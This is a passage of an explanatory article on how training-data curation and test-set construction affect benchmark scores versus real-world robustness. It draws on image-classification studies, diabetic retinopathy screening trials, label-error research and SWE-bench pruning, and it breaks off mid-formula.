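# Dataset curation: how cleaning training data affects benchmark scores and robustness in use

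## What is dataset curation, and how can a better test score hide a worse system?

Dataset curation means choosing, correcting, deleting or adding examples before using them to train or test a machine-learning model. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, the training set. The developers then measure the model on the test set, a second collection kept out of training. A test set becomes a benchmark once many developers compare their models' scores on it. ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, was the central benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, as its counterpart for language models.

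Curation usually raises benchmark scores. But a benchmark often comes from the same source as the training data and so has the same gaps. A team that removes blurred photographs from its training data may get a better score and a system that fails on blurred photographs. If the test photographs are all sharp, the score won't show that failure.

Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, split every selection method into two parts. A utility function gives each example a score, such as the likelihood that a page comes from Wikipedia. A selection mechanism turns that score into a decision, such as keeping every page above 0.9. Albalak and colleagues also adopt the common view that the best dataset most closely matches the data on which developers will evaluate the model. This is good advice as long as the evaluation resembles the way the model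 will be used.

### Four operations

*Label cleaning* means correcting or removing wrong answers in a dataset. If a trivia set gives Copenhagen as the capital of France, the cleaner changes the answer to Paris or drops the question. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) use this same mistake in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* as an example of data they expect to harm a language model if it appears often enough.

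*Deduplication* means removing copies that are exact, nearly exact or the same in meaning. When two hundred local papers reprint one agency story, the training set keeps one copy. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, recommends removing duplicates across the whole collection and then repeating the better documents, so that repetition is "a design choice, not an accident". One sign of quality it uses is how many years a document has persisted.

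*Filtering* means keeping only the examples that a rule or a classifier scores as good. One rule that Mohri and colleagues tested keeps a web page only if it contains at least two occurrences of common English words from a list of eight ("the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have", "with"). It removed about half of their raw web text. The rule removes a lot of junk, but it would also remove a Welsh recipe or a bare table of melting points.

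*Synthetic data* are training examples that a model wrote or drew. *K2-V2* used a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to write questions and answers from documents in its collection, which came to roughly 950 billion words.

Developers apply different curation operations at different stages of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents another open language model, describes a first stage that uses 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of natural text from web pages, academic PDFs and code. A later stage uses only 100 billion tokens, a mix of the highest-quality part of that text with maths problems, coding problems and other tasks.

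### Accuracy on the line

In-distribution (ID) data share the training data's source and collection method. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source or different conditions. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, an animal classifier trained on photographs from one set of wildlife cameras has to work on photographs from new cameras, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds.

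*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy across more than 3,000 models, from older methods such as nearest neighbours to then-current neural networks. In each experiment, the researchers trained models on one data source, tested them on an ID and an OOD test set, and plotted one accuracy against the other. Because accuracy cannot rise in a straight line past 100%, they rescaled both axes with the probit transform, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. On that scale, the points generally fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a later remake of the test set, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. The fit was looser for wildlife camera images, at 88.1% among models previously trained on ImageNet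 and 53.6% among those that were not.

The line generally lies below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy under shift, but the model that does better on the ID test nearly always does better on the OOD test too. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or training it on a random subset of the training set moved it along the line, not off it. The Max Planck essay similarly concludes from the ImageNet years that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but absolute scores do not.

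This result is reassuring for data curators because, if it held everywhere, a team could clean its training set and trust that a higher ID score meant a higher OOD score.

The relation between ID and OOD accuracy doesn't hold everywhere. Miller and colleagues themselves report an exception in spotting tumours in tissue images, where the OOD test comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data can even make the relation negative.

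Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, go further, arguing that the tidy line is often a product of averaging over the many kinds of example in an OOD test set. Their search method, OODSelect, finds subsets of examples related in meaning for which the line no longer holds. They found cases in which the best models in one setting were the worst in another, according to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, from MIT's medical engineering institute (IMES).

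When a better test score hides a worse system, the usual cause is a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes an example from chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model can score well by detecting the tube, but it will then miss a collapsed lung in a patient who hasn't been treated yet.

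Both findings can be true because average out-of-distribution accuracy over a large mixed test mostly follows in-distribution accuracy, while accuracy on one particular kind of case may not. This matters for curation because a filter usually removes particular kinds of examples rather than a random sample.

### Effective robustness

A model can do well on OOD data merely because it is a better model all round. To separate that from robustness proper, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness. They took 78 ordinary ImageNet models as a baseline and fitted a curve, β, that gives the OOD accuracy to expect at each level of ID accuracy. For a model f,

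effective robustness of f = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

A model on the curve scores zero, however accurate it is.

In an invented example with two models, the baseline curve predicts that the odds of a right answer on the OOD test are half the odds on the ID test. (This gives a straight line on a log-odds scale, close to the scale that Taori and colleagues used.) The first model has 80% ID accuracy (odds of 4 to 1), so the curve predicts odds of 2 to 1 on the OOD test, which is 66.7%. The model gets 72%, so its effective robustness is +5.3 points. The second model has 90% ID accuracy (9 to 1), so the curve predicts 4.5 to 1, which is 81.8%. It gets 80%, so its effective robustness is −1.8 points.

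Most people would still deploy the second model, since it is right 80% of the time under shift and the first only 72%. Effective robustness alone is therefore not a reason to prefer a model. Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes, because the two measures can have opposite signs. On one test built from video frames, models trained to resist deliberately disturbed images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points and an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their accuracy fell less under shift than expected, but it was much lower to begin with.

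In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) call models with positive effective robustness, those above the line, "exceptionally rare". None of the measures they tried consistently explained which models would have it. Increasing model size doesn't seem to produce it. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers under gradually changing conditions, the larger models of one family lost less accuracy under shift, but their better ID accuracy explained the gain.

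Shrinking a dataset at random does not particularly harm effective robustness either. When Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 stayed the same. So if a model trained on a curated dataset falls well below the line, the smaller number of examples is probably not the reason, and it makes sense to check which examples were removed.

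### A worked example

In another invented example, model A's developers cleaned their training data so hard that they removed many hard examples, which are correctly labelled ones that models tend to get wrong or learn late. Model B's developers kept them. Model A gets 98% of typical cases and 50% of hard ones right, while model B gets 97.5% and 70%.

On a test of typical cases only, A scores half a point higher than B. In use, overall accuracy depends on the share of hard cases. If 20% of cases are hard, A gets 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 50 = 88.4% and B gets 0.8 × 97.5 + 0.2 × 70 = 92.0%.

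| Share of hard cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| 2% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 5% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 20% | 88.4% | 92.0% |

B makes fewer mistakes than A once hard cases exceed about 2.4% of the total (0.5 divided by 20.5). This threshold is low because A's advantage on each typical case is so small that a few hard cases cancel it. When hard cases make up 20% of the total, A makes 1,160 mistakes in every 10,000 cases and B makes 800.

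A's half-point lead is also hard to measure. On a benchmark of 1,000 typical questions, it amounts to five questions, which could easily be due to chance. A 20-point gap on hard cases would show up clearly if the benchmark included a few hundred of them.

If the discarded examples had been mostly wrong labels, removing them might well have improved A on hard cases too. It takes an experiment to find out whether a given cleaning step raises the test score but worsens performance on hard cases.

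### Equal in what respect?

To test whether a filter helps, an experimenter compares a model trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data. The experimenter has to choose what to hold equal between the two, and that choice can determine the result. For example, a filter might keep 100,000 of a million examples.

An *equal dataset size* comparison tests a model trained on the 100,000 filtered examples against one trained on 100,000 drawn at random from the pool. This measures how useful the average kept example is. It makes the filter look better than it is, because it ignores what the 900,000 discarded examples could have added.

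With an *equal starting pool*, a model trained on the 100,000 filtered examples is compared with one trained on the whole million, so the filter has to make up for everything it removed. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), whose main finding concerns the robustness of image-text models, includes a small comparison of this kind. A filter for English captions cut 464,000 image-caption pairs to 367,000. The captions were cleaner, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.5% to 26.5%, and accuracy also fell on all five OOD test sets. Losing 97,000 pairs lowered accuracy more than the cleaning raised it, though this doesn't prove that a clean caption is worth less than a messy one.

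With *equal training compute*, both models get the same number of training steps, so the model with the smaller dataset repeats its data more often. Which model scores higher then depends on the amount of compute. Goyal, Maini and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), started from a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs and applied a popular filter that keeps about 10%. When each model had processed 128 million samples, counting repeats, the one trained on filtered data scored 7.5 points higher on average over 18 tasks. Beyond 450 million samples, the model trained on the unfiltered pool scored higher.

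They attribute this to repetition. By that point the model had trained on each filtered pair around 32 times, but on each pair in the full pool only three or four times. They assume that an example's usefulness decays exponentially, so after k earlier uses it retains (1/2)^(k/τ) of its initial value, where τ is the half-life. A good example starts out more useful than a mediocre one, but by its thirty-third use it improves the model less than a mediocre example the model hasn't seen before.

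In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered collection of web text, with DCLM-Baseline, which keeps roughly the best tenth of it. For the same total number of training tokens, ten passes over the smaller set gave better results than one pass over the larger set. This required stronger weight decay, a penalty on large model weights that limits the damage from repetition. They concluded that filtering remains worthwhile as models grow.

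Mohri and colleagues tested filters for the same two collections, along with three looser filters, and concluded that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. They applied every filter to the same pool of about 670 million tokens and let each model train for as long as it kept improving, repeating data if necessary. The strictest filter left 2.1% of the pool. The unfiltered pool gave the worst results of the six datasets at low compute and the best at high compute. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, looked unlikely to do better on the full pool than on the four looser filtered sets. To check whether the strictest filter had lost only because it left too little data, they raised its share to 100 million tokens, and a large enough model still did better on the unfiltered pool.

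The results disagree mostly because the two teams tested different conditions. Fang and Pouransari's team fixed the token budget and made only one pass through the larger collection. Mohri's team fixed the data pool and removed the compute limit. Fang and Pouransari's team had allowed for the later result in their 2025 paper. They thought that when data are much scarcer than compute, many repeats of the small set would probably do worse than a few repeats of the larger one.

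Both studies measured models' average performance, as loss on held-out text or accuracy over a batch of tasks, so neither shows how a filter affects the hard cases in the worked example. Mohri and colleagues also project that an unfiltered web collection of 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb only at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the estimate they cite for the largest training runs.

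## What happens when hard cases are left out of the test as well as the training data?

The worked example above assumed that both models are tested on hard cases. If the developers remove hard cases from the test by the same rule they applied to the training data, the two models will get similar scores even though they differ on hard cases. AI screening for diabetic eye disease is an unusually well-documented example of this problem, with a record that runs from a celebrated accuracy figure in 2016 to clinics in Thailand, the United States and Liberia.

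Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. Health services therefore regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer patients to an eye doctor, usually when the disease is more than mild. Some photographs are too dark, blurred or obstructed to judge. Graders call these ungradable, and reported accuracy depends heavily on how researchers handle them.

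### The photographs outside the test

Google's system began as a neural network described in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016). They developed it on 128,175 photographs, each graded three to seven times by members of a panel of 54 eye doctors and senior trainees. Their main test used newer photographs from EyePACS, an American screening network. They left out 1,158 of the 9,946 eligible photographs (11.6%) that the doctors had judged not fully gradable. On the other 8,788, at the setting intended for screening, the system flagged 97.5% of the photographs with disease that needed referral (its sensitivity) and cleared 93.4% of the rest (its specificity).

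Graders could read 1,745 of the 1,748 photographs in a second test set, from three French hospitals, so there was almost nothing to leave out. A set like that can't show how well a system works on poor images, even if its labels are good.

Gulshan and colleagues also ran the American test with the ungradable photographs put back, but this changed the task, because the right response to an ungradable photograph was now to refer the patient. Sensitivity barely changed, at 96.7%, while specificity fell to 84.0%. The system would therefore have referred 16% of the patients whose photographs doctors could read and had found free of referable disease, up from 6.6%. It was probably calling some readable photographs unreadable. This is a fair test of a screening service, which shouldn't send anyone home based on a photograph nobody can read, but it doesn't measure whether the system can find disease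 in a poor photograph.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Google's next large test was in Thailand, which has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, ran the system on archived photographs. They left out 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%) that the local grader, the system or both considered ungradable. In the remaining images, the system found 97% of referable disease and the local graders found 73%. The researchers warned that the exclusions may have inflated the system's performance.

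Google's researchers then observed and interviewed nurses using the system in 11 clinics (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). They found that clinics short of resources struggled to produce images of the quality the system required. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing photographs, and were especially frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye.

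None of this could have appeared in the headline figures of 2016 or 2019, because when researchers leave out ungradable images, a rejected photograph is counted as neither correct nor incorrect.

### Training or threshold?

Gulshan and colleagues' development data had a larger share of poor photographs than their test set had, even before any images were excluded from the test. Doctors had assessed the quality of 69,598 development images and found only 75.1% fully gradable, which leaves about 17,300 that weren't. The network needed such images because it was also learning to predict whether a photograph is fully gradable. At least 7,500 of them must also have had disease grades, because only 9,756 images in the whole development set lacked a full set of grades. These figures don't fit the explanation that the model failed on messy images because it was trained on clean ones, which the MIT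 Technology Review article suggests when it remarks that the model had learned from high-quality scans.

The rejections came from a safety threshold. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that an AI system might conservatively reject a photograph as ungradable because a blur or dark area could hide anatomy needed for a definite result. Developers can move such a threshold without retraining the model, and companies set it very differently. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (2025) compares two commercial systems on the same 1,716 patients. IDx-DR could not analyse the images of 438 patients (25.5%). RetCAD flagged at least one eye for exclusion in 120 patients, but produced a score for all 1,618 who had images.

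A system that always gives an answer isn't necessarily better. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes an Indian health centre where human graders could not read 50 of 686 eyes. The software accepted all but four of the 686 and flagged only 8% of those the graders could not read. If the threshold for rejecting an image is too strict, healthy people have to travel and lose a day's work, and if it is too loose, a patient can be sent home with a disease that the photograph didn't show.

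It is also unclear whether Google's threshold was too strict. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had expert adjudicators review a sample of archived images whose quality the algorithm and the local grader had rated differently. The adjudicators agreed with the algorithm's rating 71% of the time. The nurses may also have been right, because a photograph of a healthy eye can be too poor to show that the eye is healthy.

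The training data could, however, affect how well the model would have read the rejected photographs. The closest thing to an experiment is *Reproduction study using public data*, in which Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019) tried to rebuild Google's system from public images. They judged about a fifth of those images ungradable and trained one version without them, which performed no better. This is weak evidence that training on poor images does no harm. It offers little evidence on whether training on them helps a model read poor images at test time, and the rebuilt system performed much worse than the original.

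At first, the system automatically referred every patient with an ungradable image. Beede's team then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the image alongside the patient's medical records before the patient had to travel.

The prospective trial, published two years later as *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For disease that threatens vision, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and both had specificity above 95%. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) reports similar results from Indian clinics, so the system's accuracy on readable photographs seems to carry over to new places.

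The trial also referred 31.5% of patients for one or more of retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable images and poor eyesight. It enrolled only people whom staff could photograph in at least one eye. In the commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Amy Yuan and Aaron Lee call several advantages "implied but unproven", including that an algorithm judges whether an image is gradable more objectively than hurried clinic staff.

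### Seven algorithms and every photograph

Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues had already invited 23 companies to run their software on 311,604 photographs from veterans in Seattle and Atlanta, with none excluded for poor quality (*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, 2021). Five companies took part with seven algorithms, all of which had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%.

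These figures look disastrous beside Google's 97.5%, but they answer a different question. The veterans' health service refers patients with any retinopathy, however mild, and Lee and colleagues also counted ungradable photographs as cases for referral. Their counts show how much this matters:

| Reason for referral | Visits | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Ungradable photographs | 3,861 | 45.6% |
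| Mild retinopathy | 3,321 | 39.2% |
| Moderate or worse retinopathy | 1,283 | 15.2% |

An algorithm that read every gradable photograph perfectly, but never flagged an ungradable one, would have had a sensitivity of 54% on this test. So a sensitivity of 51% doesn't mean an algorithm missed half of the serious disease.

Some of the algorithms missed serious disease, though. Experts regraded the photographs from 735 visits, and Lee and colleagues compared the algorithms with the health service's graders on the gradable images that showed moderate disease or worse. The graders had caught every case. Three of the seven algorithms did about as well, but one missed 26% of the proliferative cases, the most advanced stage. Poor image quality can't fully explain those misses, because experts could read these photographs.

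The comparison between the two cities is more useful for judging the effect of image quality. Atlanta's staff routinely gave patients drops to widen their pupils and retook bad photographs, and 2.5% of visits there ended with ungradable images. In Seattle, where drops weren't routine, the figure was 16.2%. The algorithms did better overall in Atlanta. When an algorithm cleared a patient there, it was right 91% to 98% of the time, against 78% to 91% in Seattle. Part of that gap arose because Seattle had about twice the share of visits that called for referral, almost entirely due to its ungradable photographs. The patients differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the eye drops. It does suggest that better photography, as well as better models, can reduce the problem.

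### Are patients with ungradable photographs sicker?

Bad photographs don't occur at random, so leaving them out can make a test easier as well as smaller. Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, examined 19,408 Thai photographs, of which 21% were ungradable. Patients whose photographs were ungradable were older, at 66 years on average against 58, and had worse eyesight. In the Indian health centre, 42% of the eyes that human graders couldn't read had cataracts, which cloud the lens and spoil the photograph.

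Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the algorithm beat human graders with all eight types of camera, on both gradable and ungradable images, but their results contain exceptions. The algorithm picked out 96% of ungradable images from one camera but only 40% from another, where humans picked out 85%, and humans did better on a second camera too. These figures seem to measure whether the algorithm recognised that a photograph was ungradable, rather than whether it found disease in it. A quality threshold that works with one camera may therefore work badly with another.

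The most recent study, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026), still leaves hard photographs out of its accuracy figures, although it accounts for them carefully. It tested a smartphone-based camera in a general outpatient department in Monrovia. Of 1,589 adults, 232 were excluded because an eye condition, mostly dense cataract, prevented a usable photograph, and another 159 had no gradable eye. The reported sensitivity of 90.9% and specificity of 99.7% cover only the remaining 1,198, which leaves out about a quarter of the adults. The sensitivity is also based on only 11 people with referable disease, of whom the system found 10.

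The missing participants include a disproportionate number of the people screening is for. Of the 80 participants who knew they had diabetes, 28 (35%) had no gradable eye, compared with 11.7% of the final group. Eight of the 52 diabetics with a gradable eye had referable disease. If the other 28 had it at the same rate, there would be about four more cases, which is large relative to the total of 11. Sam and colleagues know of one such case for certain, because a patient with ungradable photographs attended the eye clinic, where a doctor examined the retina through a widened pupil and found referable disease.

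The people these tests leave out are older, see less well and, in Liberia, are more likely to have diabetes. They could plausibly have more retinopathy, but this evidence is indirect, because age and cataract can also ruin a photograph of a healthy retina. Finding out would require examining everyone whose photographs failed, but in Liberia only 218 of the 739 people referred to the eye clinic went.

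### Wrong answers in the answer key

Putting every hard case back into the test works only if somebody knows the right answers, because a test with wrong answers is also misleading. In retinal screening, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) found in *Who Said What* that two experts gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time. An expert regrading a photograph later agreed with their own earlier grade 70.7% of the time.

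Gulshan and colleagues kept the model fixed and reduced the number of doctors' grades used to determine each answer in the tuning set, the images used to measure performance during development. With one grade per image instead of an average of 4.5, measured performance fell by 36%. Adding more grades per training image did not improve performance. They advised spending additional grading effort on the images used for evaluation.

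An inaccurate answer key can also inflate a model's score. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues sent mainly disputed images to their expert panel, so when the algorithm and the local grader agreed, their shared answer usually counted as correct. They then had the panel check 5% of the agreed cases and extrapolated from the result. The algorithm's estimated sensitivity dropped from 97% to 86%, and the local graders' from 73% to 61%.

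General machine-learning benchmarks have the same problem. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten popular image, text and audio test sets for label errors. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels disagreed with a model's confident predictions, and online workers checked them. The workers confirmed errors in about half of the flagged examples, which amounted to 3.3% of test examples on average and about 6% of ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as its test set. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the examples the algorithm did not flag.

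Correcting the test labels usually did not change which model was best at the error rates in the original tests. On the mislabelled images alone, however, smaller networks often beat larger ones once the labels were right. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, VGG-11 would overtake the larger VGG-19 after a rise of 5 points. They attribute this to larger networks being better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes, which uncorrected test labels count as correct. The effect matters most to teams whose own data are messier than ImageNet.

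### Agreement as a filter

A common way to get a clean answer key is to keep only the examples on which annotators agree. This removes wrong labels, but also difficult cases. In Gulshan and colleagues' American test set, all eight doctors agreed on 85.6% of the photographs without referable disease and on only 19.6% of those with it. Restricting the test to unanimous cases would discard four-fifths of the diseased photographs and reduce their share of the test set from 7.8% to about 2%.

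ImageNet-V2, the remake of the ImageNet test, shows how far this choice can move a score. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new candidate photographs and showed them to online workers in grids, each with the name of a class. The workers ticked the images that contained it. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it. From one pool of candidates the team built three test sets:

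| How the team chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The same models seemed either to lose nearly 12 points on new data or to improve, depending on how much agreement the team required, but their ranking hardly changed.

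In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the first version's 11.8-point drop to chance in the workers' votes. That version was supposed to be as hard as the original, so the drop had looked like a real failure to generalise. But with about ten votes per image, a measured frequency is only a rough estimate. An image that 60% of all workers would tick still has a 38% chance of getting seven or more votes out of ten. The new pool contained many such middling images, so when Recht's team picked images with high measured frequencies, they included many whose true frequencies were lower. This made the new test harder than it appeared. After Engstrom and colleagues collected more votes and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the drop (plus or minus 1.5) remained unexplained.

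### Pruned benchmarks and missing speakers

In speech recognition, it can be similarly tempting to drop the speakers a system transcribes worst as outliers. Suppose 100 speakers each say the same number of words in a test, and a system gets 5% of words wrong for 95 of them and 40% wrong for the other five. Its overall error rate is 6.75%. Dropping the five lowers the rate to 5%, a fall of about a quarter, even though the system hasn't changed. That would be fair if the five had broken microphones, but high error rates often follow accent or dialect. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five companies' systems of the time and found average error rates of 35% for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones.

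Benchmarks for language models have been pruned more heavily. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix real software faults, and automatic tests check each fix. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had programmers review 1,699 of the problems and filtered out 68% of them because the descriptions were too vague, the tests might reject valid fixes, or they had another serious flaw. The best score for GPT-4o, then a leading model, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33% on the 500 problems in the new one.

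To check whether it had removed broken problems or just hard ones, OpenAI grouped the problems by how long a programmer would need to solve them. If the pruning had only shifted the mix towards easy problems, scores within each difficulty group would have stayed the same. They rose, as expected if many of the discarded problems had been unfair. The same check would work for retinal photographs or speakers, given a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model under test.

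Correcting a benchmark's answer key can also expose model failures that the errors had hidden. When a few per cent of the answers are known to be wrong, people may treat a model that scores 95% as practically perfect and not examine its mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguity. The leading models of the time still failed on some elementary maths word problems, and the models were now clearly at fault rather than the questions.

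Even a cleaned test needs checking again as models improve. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training. It had also audited problems that its models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. As models solve the valid problems, the broken ones make up a growing share of the rest, and nobody can tell them from the hardest valid problems by scores alone.

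## Does correcting training labels make a model more robust?

Correcting training labels can make a model more robust. Wrong training labels change the model itself, unlike wrong test labels, which mislead people who read its score. The best evidence that correction helps comes from models that had memorised their wrong labels. The case for correction is weaker when annotators disagree because an image is ambiguous, since a single "correct" label discards information.

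### How software finds wrong labels

Rechecking a million labels by hand is expensive, so curators often use a model to pick out the suspicious ones. A common method is confident learning, which was used in the search for errors in popular test sets described in the previous section. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes how it works.

The method starts from out-of-sample predicted probabilities, which are the probabilities a model gives each possible label for examples it hasn't trained on. If the model had trained on an example, it might just have memorised the label, even if the label was wrong. Northcutt and colleagues split the dataset into four parts, train a model on three and use it to predict the labels in the fourth, then repeat this until every example has a prediction.

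Each class then gets its own threshold. The threshold for "fox" is the average probability the model assigns to "fox" across images labelled fox. If the model is overconfident about foxes, this threshold rises, which stops the method from classifying too many images as foxes.

Finally, the method counts disagreements. An image labelled fox counts as a probable dog if its dog probability reaches the dog threshold. If an image reaches several thresholds, the most probable class wins. If it reaches none, the method leaves it out of the count. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs:

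| Photograph labelled "fox" | Probability of fox | Probability of dog | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | Counts as a fox |
| B | 0.07 | 0.90 | Counts as a mislabelled dog |
| C | 0.25 | 0.70 | Not counted |

Confident learning doesn't flag C's label as wrong, because C's dog probability of 0.70 is low compared with those of images labelled dog. A simpler rule that always treats the most probable class as correct would flag the label.

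Suppose the method counts 60 of 100 photographs labelled fox as foxes, 15 as dogs and 25 as neither. It leaves out the 25 and estimates that 15 in 75, or 20%, of the fox labels are wrong. A curator can delete the 15 photographs counted as dogs, or the 20 whose dog probability exceeds their fox probability by the most. The final model trains on the remaining photographs, with extra weight on classes that lost examples to mislabelling.

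Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones under certain conditions, one of which is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. This is partly realistic, since people are more likely to label a leopard "jaguar" than "bathtub". But they are more likely to mislabel a blurred leopard than a sharp one, and the assumption rules that out. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch between the errors that confident learning flagged and those that humans recognised. Some of the flagged images may be difficult rather than mislabelled (see the next section).

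Cleaning ImageNet this way moderately raised accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with artificially switched labels, the method beat seven others. But the artificial errors matched the method's assumption about label errors, and the CIFAR-10 models were tested only on the ordinary test set, so these results provide little evidence about robustness.

### When the better score belongs to the worse model

Sanyal and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for clean labels. They showed that label noise can reverse the usual relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, so that models that score higher on data like their training data score lower on data that differs from it.

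One of their experiments used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colour, to train networks to tell whether a digit was below 5. The researchers flipped some of the training labels at random. They tied the colour to the label for 35% of the digits in one part of the training data and 70% in another, but only 10% in the OOD test. They trained small networks of various widths until each one reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were wrong.

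The other experiment used satellite photographs of five kinds of site. In 90% of the training images, each kind of site was matched to a particular region of the world, so the region was a spurious clue. The OOD test used photographs from a later period, without that planted link. Sanyal and colleagues trained about 400 models, varying the architecture, width and training settings. With clean labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but when the models had fully memorised noisy labels, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose.

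A team that picked its model by in-distribution score would then tend to pick one of the worst under new conditions. The reversal occurred only when label noise and the spurious clue were both present.

The researchers in the satellite experiment flipped labels with a probability of one half, which is extreme, although with five classes the true label can still be the most common one. Few curated datasets are this noisy, but some scraped ones come close. In Clothing1M, a set of product photographs from shopping websites, about 38% of the labels are wrong in the subset that also has clean labels. The experiment shows that the reversal can happen with realistic images, but not that it happens at the error rates of a few per cent found in popular benchmarks.

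### Why memorised mistakes do harm under shift

The explanation combines memorised noise, many irrelevant features, and a shift in those features. Suppose a handwritten 3 is wrongly labelled "5 or above". Its shape points to the right answer, so a model can reproduce the wrong label only by relying on something else, such as the colour or a stray speck. Each memorised mistake can make the model rely on more of these irrelevant features. They do little harm on the ID test, where they vary much as they did in training. But if they all shift in directions that push the model towards the wrong answer, their small effects add up.

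Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. A positive total means one class and a negative total the other. Suppose that a model uses k irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. The shift pushes these features against their weights by γ on average, with a random spread of σ. If no example has a total above C, and C is less than kτγ, then the shift turns a positive answer into a negative one with a probability of at least

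1 − exp(−k(τγ − C/k)² / 2σ²M²).

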